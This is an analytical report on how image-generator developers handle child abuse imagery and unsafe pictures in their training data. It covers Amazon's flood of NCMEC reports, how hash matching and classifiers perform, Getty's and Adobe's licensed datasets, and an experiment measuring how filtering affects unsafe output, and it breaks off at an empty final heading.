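Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal made the model harder to find but did not delete existing copies or the models others had built from it. In an analysis for the Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn treats the sites that host models as partly responsible for reducing the risk that models will produce such material. A site can stop new downloads even when the original developer no longer offers the model.

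Researchers still build on LAION's work. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) used part of Re-LAION-5B to make a smaller dataset with new captions. Aubin and colleagues checked their LAION images for *MONET* against the vetted release, which was also part of Re-LAION-5B. LAION has moved into other media and announced a collection of 13 million hours of video in its *News & releases*.

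DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B, also takes links from Common Crawl, and the two lists overlap substantially, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). If a bad link is in both lists, removing it from one leaves it in the other.

Lists of links also become harder to check over time. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that images disappear as websites change. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may have trained on material that an auditor can no longer see. Publishing the images themselves would solve this, but the publisher would then distribute any illegal ones among them.

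Some newer open-weight models have better protections but less open training data. Black Forest Labs, for example, filters its training data but doesn't publish a list of the images. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were also better in some ways but less transparent about their training. Filtering may well have made these datasets much safer than LAION-5B, but outsiders can't search them for abuse images as Thiel did with LAION-5B.

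## Amazon's scan of its training data for child abuse images

Developers who keep their training data private have to search it for abuse images themselves. Amazon did so in 2025 and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC, while the other companies that searched their training data sent only a handful in total. Amazon deleted the flagged material before training its models. Its findings were almost useless as crime reports, and much of the public misunderstood what they showed for about six months.

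### How perceptual hash matching works

Amazon's tool compared files with a database of known abuse images of real victims. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains to developers that this requires both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of fingerprints from an organisation such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation.

The software first turns each picture into a fingerprint. In one of the simplest methods, it shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of squares, removes the colour and calculates the average brightness. It then writes a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every other square. The resulting 64 digits are the fingerprint. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes the squares only slightly, so nearly all the digits stay the same.

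Next, the software measures the distance between this fingerprint and each one on the list by counting the positions where the digits differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two positions, so their distance is 2. The fingerprint of a copy usually has a distance close to 0 from that of the original, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of the 64 positions.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the largest distance that counts as a match. A threshold of 0 would miss many resized copies. A higher one catches those, and perhaps copies that someone has cropped or written on, but it also matches more unrelated pictures with similar fingerprints.

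These false matches can multiply very quickly. If every digit of an unrelated fingerprint were a coin toss, the chance that two fingerprints differ in at most *d* positions would be

(number of ways to choose up to *d* of the 64 positions) / 2⁶⁴.

A developer who compares each of 1 billion harmless images with 1 million known fingerprints makes a quadrillion comparisons. The table shows how many false matches to expect.

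| Largest distance that counts as a match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 8 | 278,000 |
| 10 | 10 million |

Real tools use longer fingerprints (PDQ's have 256 digits), which keeps unrelated pictures further apart. But the formula assumes the digits are random, and many real pictures share a layout, like the bee and the coffee mug in *MONET*, so false matches can be more common than the formula implies.

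Hash matching finds only catalogued images, and even a very loose threshold would catch a new one only by accident.

### What Amazon reported

*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account of the case. NCMEC's count of reports that companies marked as AI-related rose at least fifteenfold in 2025.

| Period | AI-related reports to NCMEC |
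|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 485,000, including 380,000 from Amazon |
| All of 2025 | More than 1 million, most of them from Amazon |

The half-year figures come from *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* by Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report AI-related abuse. She calculates that reports from Amazon's AI division rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day.

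Amazon told Bloomberg that about 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", meaning data obtained from outside sources, including the public web. None of the reports concerned AI-generated images. The company said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. It also said that, as of January 2026, it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM.

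Amazon did not say what percentage of its matches were false, so nobody outside the company knows how many abuse images it found. As a rough comparison, LAION found at most 2,236 known links to abuse images among 5.85 billion entries. At that rate, a collection would need about a trillion images to yield 380,000 matches. Amazon may have used worse sources, its data may have contained many duplicates, and its tool would have caught altered copies that LAION's exact matching missed. Still, the gap is so large that false matches probably account for much of the total.

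A loose threshold makes sense for deleting training data. A developer loses almost nothing by removing a few hundred thousand harmless pictures from a collection of billions, and keeping an abuse image could do real harm. But somebody has to read each report to NCMEC and decide whether a child is in danger. Amazon could have used two thresholds, deleting every possible match but reporting only the close ones.

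### Why NCMEC could not act on the reports

Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, the NCMEC service that receives these reports, told Bloomberg that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without that information, NCMEC can't get an image taken down, and police can't look for the person who posted it. She called the reports "inactionable". NCMEC later told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file or its hash.

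Amazon replied that it didn't have the information, because of how it had obtained the data. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a longer statement in which Amazon says it warned NCMEC about this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel. Amazon kept that channel separate so these reports would not get in the way of its more useful ones. US law did not require it to supply the missing details.

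The warning and the separate channel count in Amazon's favour, but its explanation covers only the missing origin. A tool that matches fingerprints must have had access to each file or its fingerprint when it found a match, so buying or copying the data from someone else doesn't explain why the files and fingerprints were missing too. The reporting system is partly to blame because, as Pfefferkorn notes, it has no dedicated field for a perceptual hash. NCMEC also told her that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so it had plenty of opportunity to mention them.

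Better records would have solved most of this. Every entry in LAION-5B had a link, so David Thiel's team could pass its findings to people able to act on them. A developer can do the same if it stores the web address or supplier of each file and the date it was collected. If it buys data from another company, it can require those records in the contract. Amazon did not tell Bloomberg how it had obtained its outside data. It protected its models by deleting its own copies, but any originals on the web may still be there.

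Checking the matches by hand would also have been feasible. At ten seconds each, all 380,000 would take one person about 1,060 hours, or a little over half a year of work. That is a lot of abuse imagery for anyone to look at, and the law limits who may do it. But checking a random sample of 1,000 would take less than three hours and give the share of false matches to within about three percentage points. Amazon could have put that estimate at the top of its first batch of reports.

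### What other companies said about their scans

Bloomberg asked other large developers whether they scan training data for CSAM.

| Company | What it said |
|---|---|
| Google | It scans, has found possible CSAM and reported it |
| OpenAI | It scans, has found possible CSAM and reported it |
| Meta | It scans and would report any CSAM; it did not say whether it had found any |
| Anthropic | It scans and has not reported any from its training data |

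According to McNulty, companies other than Amazon sent very few reports, and those reports contained enough detail for NCMEC to pass them on to the police.

These answers are not enough to rank the companies, because a company with few reports may have clean data, a strict threshold or a weak scan. The companies may also count different things. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it reports "confirmed" CSAM from its training data, whereas Amazon reported possible matches. To compare the companies, an outsider would need to know how many files each one scanned, which lists it used and what threshold it set. None of the five gave Bloomberg those figures.

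David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said that many more AI companies had asked for help with cleaning datasets over the previous year, including some of the largest. (Amazon did not use Thorn's tools for its scan.) He said that anyone who copies a large part of the internet will also copy abuse images. If that is right, a developer that has web data and reports nothing should explain why.

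### How the reports became a story about AI-generated images

The form companies use to report to NCMEC has a "Generative AI" checkbox. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking it means that a file is believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also tick it when a user asks a chatbot for abuse material or uploads a real abuse image with a prompt. Amazon ticked it for old photographs it had found in training data.

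At least 78% of the 485,000 reports in NCMEC's half-year figures had nothing to do with AI-generated images. But when the New York Times published the figures in July 2025, its headline was about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. NCMEC followed with a blog post about an "alarming increase". Pfefferkorn considers the post more careful than the article, but it didn't explain that the checkbox could mean several things. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

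Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published its findings. She argued that the form needed separate options for the different ways AI can be involved, and that NCMEC had known about the ambiguity since at least February 2025, when she and a colleague interviewed its staff. NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system over several years, partly to allow more detail. It added that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, that a better form can't supply details a company leaves out, and that Amazon had chosen not to give any.

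Both have a point, but the form would have been easier to fix than Amazon's data, because Amazon already had the information it needed to select an option for "found in training data". Pfefferkorn also blames Amazon, and drafted the few sentences it could have sent at the start to explain that the reports come from training data, the threshold is loose, many reports are probably false, and none is known to be AI-generated.

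Her conclusion that reports of AI-generated abuse images are rare goes a little further than her figures allow. Without Amazon's reports, about 105,000 remain for the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024. About 75,000 of these came from OpenAI. Some of the 105,000 will concern real photographs or written requests, and OpenAI points out that several reports can cover the same user or image, so the number of AI-generated images among them is unknown. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) still describes such images as a small share of all CSAM.

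The mistake is easy to repeat, because the number of reports depends on how hard companies look as well as how much there is to find. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) warns that reports may rise as more organisations get good detection tools, even if the amount of abuse doesn't. ROOST makes free safety software, including Coop, a program for reviewing and reporting flagged images.

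### OpenAI's classifier for images on no list

Many companies run a classifier alongside hash matching to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, for example, describes using both on everything its users upload. Thorn and Google offer these classifiers to other companies, but until recently no maker of such a classifier had published a proper account of how well it worked.

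On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier and a model card, a document that describes a model's data, performance and weaknesses. The classifier scores how likely each image is to show child sexual abuse and separately signals whether the abuse image may be AI-generated. If used carefully, the second signal could help companies tick NCMEC's checkbox correctly. The tool is free, but OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

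With NCMEC's help, OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted data from past cases. This is probably the best material available, but it includes only cases that somebody noticed, so the kinds of images that earlier tools and reviewers tended to miss may be scarce in both the training and test data.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, single out the results by race. In the test on stored images, the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images of Black children and 10% to 16% of the rest, so if the test images are representative, an abuse image of a Black child is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. The cause is not yet clear, and Rodriguez and colleagues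 say OpenAI should be expected to investigate it.

They expect other classifiers to have similar gaps but can't check, because their makers publish no comparable figures. Their praise for OpenAI's openness seems deserved, but they assessed OpenAI's own numbers and did not test the classifier themselves. One of them, Camille François, also works at ROOST, which OpenAI chose as a launch partner.

According to ROOST's summary of the model card, the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card explains that precision on test images can be very different from precision on real traffic.

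OpenAI tested its new classifier on real traffic. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%.

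This would spare reviewers from viewing almost 500 images unnecessarily. It doesn't show that the classifier finds more abusive images, or how many both tools miss.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own:

| Company | Result |
|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban |
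| SafetyKit | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children |

These percentages can't be compared directly. The figure from fal is the precision for the images to which the classifier assigned the highest confidence, and SafetyKit's is the recall for one kind of image. The ban rate at invideo AI depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.

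### Why the results may not carry over to training data

The 48% cut in human reviews was measured on images people uploaded to ChatGPT, not on training data. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) cautions that the result may not hold even for other online services. Training data is a harder case because abuse images are probably much rarer in it than among uploads from people trying to misuse a chatbot.

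Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. If one upload in 1,000 were abusive, nearly half of the flagged uploads would show abuse. Now suppose one image in a million is abusive in a web collection, which is still several times the rate that Thiel's team confirmed in LAION-5B. Out of a billion images, the same classifier would flag about a million, of which 850, or about one in 1,200, would show abuse.

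A developer could still delete all one million images, since they make up only 0.1% of the data. It should not report them all, or NCMEC would again receive a huge number of reports, as it did from Amazon. It could have specialists review the images with the highest scores and report those they confirm, with the address of each image.

Deleting every image that scores above a threshold would also reproduce the classifier's racial gap in the training data. Based on the recall figures on the model card, more than a third of the new abuse images of Black children would remain, compared with at most a sixth of those of other children. A lower threshold would catch more abuse images but would also delete more harmless pictures, including ordinary family photographs.

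OpenAI's model card calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems, and ROOST has started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into their accuracy. For developers who filter training data, the most useful test would include very many ordinary web images, because the false-positive rate on those largely determines how many flags a reviewer would have to check to find one image of child abuse.

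## Image generators trained on licensed and moderated photo libraries

Amazon, OpenAI and LAION gathered huge amounts of material from outside sources and then tried to remove the worst of it. A developer can instead start with a stock library, a collection of pictures that photographers and illustrators offer for sale and that staff check before customers can buy them. Getty Images, a photo agency, and Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, have trained image generators largely on such libraries. Both companies call their generators "commercially safe", a term that mainly means a customer who uses a picture is unlikely to be sued over it, rather than that the model is unlikely to produce violent or sexual pictures.

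### How Adobe Stock admits a picture

Adobe's *Account and submission guidelines* ban nudity, violence, self-harm, hateful content and "excessive gore" from its library, Adobe Stock. A picture of a recognisable person needs a model release, a signed document in which that person agrees to its commercial use. For a child, a parent or guardian signs. Contributors have to leave out logos and can't name well-known people or fictional characters in titles or keywords. Adobe Stock accepted tasteful nudes until about 2024, so Adobe may have trained its earlier models on some.

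According to Adobe, moderators then judge each picture individually, checking its sharpness, releases and keywords and considering whether customers are likely to want it. The common reasons listed for refusal include blur, missing paperwork, extra limbs in AI-generated pictures and similarity to existing stock, but not violence or nudity.

In its EU moderation report for 2025, Adobe (2026) counts 925,550 actions against nudity and sexual content on Adobe Stock, and none against violence and gore. A library this large has almost certainly received some violent pictures, so the zero probably reflects how Adobe counts its actions. Adobe also uses hash matching to detect CSAM in files that users upload to its servers, and people check the matches before Adobe reports them to NCMEC.

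Adobe Stock grows so fast that it is hard to review every picture carefully. The photographer Robert Kneschke counted more than 29 million AI-generated images accepted per month in early 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Reviewing those images alone for ten seconds each would take more than 500 people working full time. Unless Adobe's team is very large, many pictures must get only a glance. Contributors sometimes waited more than two months for a review, and in May 2025 Adobe limited how much each of them could upload.

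### What Getty leaves out and what it promises

Getty launched its generator in September 2023. It trained the model on its "creative" pictures, the kind that advertisers buy, and left out its news photographs, as Axios' *New Getty AI image maker aims to be lawsuit-safe* (2023) reported. News photographs often show famous people and brands, which can lead to legal claims. Leaving them out probably also removed most of Getty's pictures of wars, accidents and crime scenes.

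Andrea Gagliano, who leads Getty's AI work, said in TechTarget's *Creating a clean generative AI data set with Getty Images* that the model "has never seen a picture of Donald Trump" and will not generate one. Leaving him out of the training data should protect against fakes better than banning his name in prompts, which users could get around as they did with DALL·E 3's banned words. But this protection covers only famous people, and only what the model learned in training. Getty's documentation for the current model lists images as well as text among the inputs. If a user can supply a photograph of a real person, the model doesn't need to have learned that person's face.

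Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* offers customers legal protection starting at $50,000 per generated image, and Adobe covers intellectual property claims against its enterprise customers. These promises give both companies a good reason to keep trademarks and famous characters out of the training data, but much less reason to worry about suggestive pictures of models who signed releases, since those are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

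### The AI-generated images in Firefly's training data

Adobe released its image generator, Firefly, in 2023 and said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock. It contrasted Firefly with rivals such as Midjourney, which was trained on pictures scraped from the web. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that some of Firefly's training images were made with those rivals' generators. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* puts the share at about 5% and traces the finding to statements in Adobe's discussion group on Discord.

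Adobe trained its Firefly image generator partly on images made with Midjourney. Contributors had sold these images through Adobe Stock, and Adobe did not exclude them when it assembled the training data. Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that the library by then held 57 million AI-generated images, or 14% of the total. Adobe also paid these contributors the bonus it gave photographers for the use of their work in training.

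Adobe answered that every picture in the library, including the AI-generated ones, goes through rigorous moderation for things like trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. That is a reasonable answer about what the pictures show, but not about how Midjourney learned to make them. Moderators should have caught an openly violent image whether it came from a camera or from Midjourney. They can't tell whether a generated face closely resembles someone who signed no release but whose photograph Midjourney scraped.

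The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) reports the views of Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor. She thought the AI images in Firefly's training data probably didn't make it less commercially safe, but said they undermined the idea that it was different from its competitors. Both points seem right, because the 5% is poor evidence that Firefly is dangerous but good evidence that Adobe described its data too favourably.

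In April 2025, Kneschke counted 313 million AI-generated images and 342 million others in the library, so nearly 48% were AI-generated, up from 2.5% two years earlier. Adobe disputes the percentage. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* forbid contributors to put artists' names, notable people or famous brands in their prompts. However, moderators see the finished picture and its title, and may have no way to verify the prompt.

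It is unclear how many of these images Adobe's newer models were trained on. The EU's disclosure form covers synthetic data that the developer created or had others create on its behalf. Adobe did neither for a Midjourney picture that a contributor sold through Adobe Stock, so it could fill in the form correctly without mentioning the picture.

### Where Getty and Adobe get their data in 2026

The training data for Getty's image generator has changed since 2023. According to AIwire (2025), an earlier version used only Getty's own library of about 200 million images. The version released in November 2025 is Fibo Lite, a model from the Israeli company Bria, and Getty Images says it was trained on 479 million licensed images. These come from Getty and other libraries, such as Alamy, Freepik and Depositphotos.

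Bria requires each supplier to guarantee that its pictures were made by humans and show no public figures or harmful material. It then runs its own filter for harmful content and periodically audits its suppliers. The guarantee lets Bria hold the supplier responsible, but it doesn't help detect AI-generated pictures that contributors passed off as photographs. Bria also records where each file came from, so it could trace the supplier of any illegal image it found, which Amazon said it could not do itself.

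Getty Images states in its model card that the model was trained on no data scraped from the internet, but this is true only of the parts that Bria trained. Bria (2026) discloses in its own summary that Fibo contains two ready-made components from other companies, and that it can't vouch for the origin of their training data. One is a language model from Hugging Face that interprets the prompt and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, including web text. The other, from Alibaba, compresses pictures during training and turns the finished result back into pixels. Alibaba has not published a summary of that component's training data.

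The language model probably matters less for safety than scraped pictures would. Its training text may include a great deal about Donald Trump or torture, but an image generator needs pictures to draw either convincingly. Still, Getty's card alone would mislead a customer. The card also dates the training data to October 2023, while Getty's summary gives June 2025, so at least one is out of date.

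Adobe has moved further from training only on a stock library. It says on its website that it trains Firefly on licensed content and works whose copyright has expired, and that it does not mine the web. Adobe's (2025) summary for Firefly Image Model 5 describes a wider mixture of more than 1 billion images. Besides licensed pictures, it lists OpenImages (a public dataset of openly licensed images), unnamed private datasets, synthetic images from Adobe's own models, and pictures that Adobe found on sites such as Flickr.

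Adobe says it took only limited numbers of pictures from these sites, all of them in the public domain or with their rights waived by the owners. It searched for them rather than running a crawler. These limits matter for copyright but not much for safety, because anyone can upload a picture to a photo-sharing site under a permissive licence without the consent of the person in it. Adobe Stock doesn't accept public domain pictures from contributors, so its moderators would not have checked these on submission. Adobe relies instead on a CSAM scan, other classifiers and human moderation, much as a developer would with images from the web.

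For Firefly Video Model 2, released in August 2026, Adobe (2026) also hired creators and production teams to film new material. Commissioned footage is probably the easiest kind to vouch for, since the developer can decide what the crew films and collect every signed release during the shoot. Adobe doesn't say how much of the training data was commissioned.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) gave the summary for Image Model 5 a C+ for transparency. The summary scored 100% for its account of user data but only about 17% for that of private data sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the training data went through a stock library's checks.

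### Moderation for sale and moderation for safety

The two kinds of moderation overlap because most advertisers don't want gore or pornography. Banning nudity from a library also makes it harder for a model trained on it to combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, the danger that Thorn described. This matters because stock libraries contain many pictures of children.

Moderators who check whether a picture is fit for sale can miss harms that arise from how people use it. In 2023 Adobe faced criticism for selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Hamas war. Such a picture can be sharp and free of gore and trademarks, yet still mislead people if a news site publishes it as real. According to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024), Adobe later banned titles implying that a generated image shows a newsworthy event and expanded its moderation.

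Adobe says it moderates training data to meet its harmful content policy, which it wrote for material people publish on its services. Adobe bans graphic violence but may make exceptions for documentary, educational, artistic and newsworthy material. Those exceptions make sense on a website, where a reader can see why a photograph of a massacre is there, but a model can learn what the wounds look like regardless of why somebody published the photograph. Adobe does not explain whether it applies the exceptions to training data.

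Getty also filters prompts and finished images, but warns in its model card that these filters sometimes fail and that the model may create offensive pictures of people by merging features it learned separately. Neither the card nor Adobe's summaries state how often the models produce unsafe images, and the AI Accountability Lab graded Adobe's disclosure rather than its pictures. The claim that clean data produces a safe model therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues.

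### What licensed data costs

A licensed collection is much smaller than the raw web, but it can be as large as a web collection after filtering.

| Collection | Images |
|---|---|
| Getty's library, used for an earlier model | About 200 million |
| Bria's data, used for Getty's current model | 479 million |
| WeLM-Image's web data after filtering | 600 million |
| Firefly Image Model 5 | More than 1 billion |
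| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion |

Price is a bigger obstacle than size for most developers. LAION-5B cost roughly $10,000, which would have licensed at most a tiny fraction of the pictures it lists. Getty already had a library, and it shares its generator's revenue with contributors every year. Part of each payment depends on how many of a contributor's files Getty used, and part on how well their pictures sell in the ordinary way. Bria instead uses software to estimate how much each supplier's data contributed to the generated images. Adobe pays Adobe Stock contributors a bonus, but they can't opt out of having their work used for training. A licence is therefore weaker evidence of consent than it sounds, especially for photographers who joined before image generators existed.

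Licensed libraries are also biased. Getty acknowledges that its data links some occupations with a particular gender or ethnicity, as the web images used to train DALL·E 2 did, and says it tries to correct this through prompting and model design. Pictures that sell well may show a narrower range of workplaces and people than exist, even if no safety filter removes any images.

The narrower subject matter is partly deliberate. A generator that can't draw a president or a battlefield still suits an advertising agency, but a history publisher might find it useless. Adobe says users often ask for a wider choice of models. Its Firefly app now offers models from Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and Kling alongside Adobe's own, as Adobe (2026) announced in November. Users can pick a model or let Adobe's software choose one. A picture made in the app may therefore come from a model that Adobe did not train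 and that its assurances about its own training data don't cover.

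## A controlled test of how unsafe training images affect an image generator

Getty and Adobe don't publish how often their generators produce unsafe images, and such figures wouldn't show how much the training data contributed. Measuring that requires training the same model on cleaner and dirtier data and comparing the results. OpenAI did this with two GLIDE models in 2022 but didn't publish the rates of unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues did it in 2026, in more than 30 training runs, and published the rates.

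### How the experiment worked

The researchers used PRX-1.2B, an image generator with 1.2 billion weights. One training run took about 15 hours on eight specialised chips, so they could repeat the training many times.

They took 7.94 million captioned pictures from three public collections of AI-generated images. Most were made with FLUX, an image generator from Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs. They then used a classifier called LlavaGuard to sort the pictures into safe and unsafe. Its nine unsafe categories include nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and disasters. LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000 pictures, or 1.2%, as unsafe.

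The researchers made several datasets from this collection. They removed every flagged picture to bring the flagged share to 0%, and added copies of flagged pictures to raise it to 5% and 9.6%. They also made smaller datasets of 1 million and 100,000 pictures. They kept the model's design and training settings the same throughout.

Each trained model then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. 1,000 prompts were harmless, and 9,000 were meant to produce unsafe images, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers evaluated the images. The other three classifiers matter because LlavaGuard had also been used to filter the training data.

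### What happened as the share of unsafe images rose

The table gives LlavaGuard's verdicts for the four datasets of about 8 million pictures.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts only | Prompts seeking unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (unaltered) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

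All four classifiers measured the lowest rate for the filtered model, but their figures for it ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. It is therefore much clearer that filtering lowered the rate than by how much.

Chance also affects training, so the researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models from five random starting points each and generated five sets of pictures with every model. Every rate for the filtered data (11.4% to 20.1%) was below every rate for the unaltered data (20.6% to 22.9%). The published table seems to contain an error, since its first row repeats its first column exactly for both datasets, but the two ranges wouldn't overlap even if the repeated figures were left out.

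The overall rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts, because the benefit of filtering appears only when people try to get unsafe images. If only one prompt in 100 was meant to produce an unsafe image, and 1% of the pictures for the other 99 were unsafe anyway or flagged by mistake, the overall rate would be about 1.2% with or without filtering.

Friedrich and colleagues write that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from such people. That figure comes from comparing the 5% dataset (28.2%) with the 0% dataset (18.3%). But the researchers created the 5% dataset by adding copies. For a developer who starts with the unaltered collection, filtering lowers the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about a fifth.

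In the first version of the paper, from May, Friedrich and colleagues also describe a "17-fold amplification", because 1.2% of the training images were unsafe but 20.6% of the output was. These rates aren't comparable, since nine tenths of the prompts asked for something unsafe. On harmless prompts, 0.9% of the same model's output was unsafe, which is less than the 1.2% in its training data. The same calculation would also give an infinite amplification for the filtered model, which had no unsafe training images but still produced some unsafe output.

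### Share or number of unsafe images

The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when they were part of the full collection, and 26.2% when they were part of a dataset of 1 million. With the share held at 1.2%, the model trained on 1 million pictures produced 21.5%, which was not significantly different from the larger model's rate. The researchers conclude that the share matters rather than the number. (The model trained on only 100,000 pictures did worse, at 23.5%, perhaps because its data had too little variety.)

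A larger share also means the model sees unsafe pictures more often, because every model trained on the same total number of pictures, counting repeats. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on data that was 0.6% unsafe for twice the usual time. It saw twice as many unsafe pictures, but its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share instead added 1.6 percentage points. This supports their conclusion, although the evidence comes from one model.

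The copied pictures are a more serious limitation. In the full-size 9.6% dataset, each unsafe picture appeared nearly nine times on average. The 1-million version had no added copies, but the model went through it more often, so it was still trained on each unsafe picture about 26 times, compared with about three times for the unaltered collection. The experiment therefore can't show what 800,000 *different* unsafe pictures would do, and they might well have a larger effect.

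The researchers summarise the results with a curve, in which *p* is the percentage of training images that are unsafe:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*¹·¹⁶ / (1.2¹·¹⁶ + *p*¹·¹⁶).

When *p* is 0, the formula gives 16.6%. As *p* grows, the result approaches about 27%, with half of the rise occurring by the time *p* reaches 1.2%. The researchers fitted the formula's four parameters to only seven models, so it is a convenient summary of their results but doesn't establish a general law. They also infer from it that uncurated web data is already at the halfway point, but their 1.2% figure comes from AI-generated pictures.

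The steepness of the curve near zero is what matters most to a developer. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by only 0.9 percentage points, while cutting it from 1.2% to 0% lowered it by about four. A filter with a recall of 50% would reduce a share of 1.2% to 0.6%. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, the model trained on 0.6% produced 18.4% unsafe images, compared with 20.0% at 1.2% and 15.6% at 0%. Removing half of the unsafe pictures brought only a little over a third of the benefit of removing them all, which is a good reason to set a low filter threshold.

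### Whether filtering made the pictures worse

Filtering barely affected image quality. FID, a standard measure that compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, was 28.1 for the model trained on filtered data and 27.9 for the one trained on unfiltered data, where lower is better. Measures of how well pictures matched their prompts and how much people would like them also barely changed. These small differences are unsurprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the data.

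Averages like these can miss damage to particular subjects, such as the loss of pictures of women that OpenAI found its filter had caused. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared image generators trained with and without filtering that removed most pictures of children. An overall quality measure showed no significant change in most tests. Yet one of the two filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and both drew mothers who looked older.

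Filtering the 7.94 million pictures with LlavaGuard took about 370 chip-hours, roughly three times as much as training the model once. At that rate, a billion pictures would take about 47,000 chip-hours. For a developer training a much larger model, filtering would be a smaller share of the total computing time.

### Nudity responded more than violence

The effect of filtering varied greatly between categories. The table gives the percentage of all 10,000 generated pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each one.

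| Category | Share of flagged training images | Output at 0% unsafe data | At 1.2% | At 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Filtering the unaltered collection cut nudity in the output by about 40% but violence by only 9%. Developers who use the same kind of filter for both, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, should therefore not assume that it works equally well on each.

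Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas hate and humiliation depend more on context. For example, a picture of one person pointing at another can be friendly or cruel. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence on self-harm is thin. The original collection had only about 190 self-harm pictures, and the researchers reached the higher shares of unsafe images by adding equal numbers of copies from each category. The model must have seen those few pictures many times, so the small rise is weak evidence of what a large and varied set of self-harm images would do.

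### Unsafe images from a model trained on safe ones

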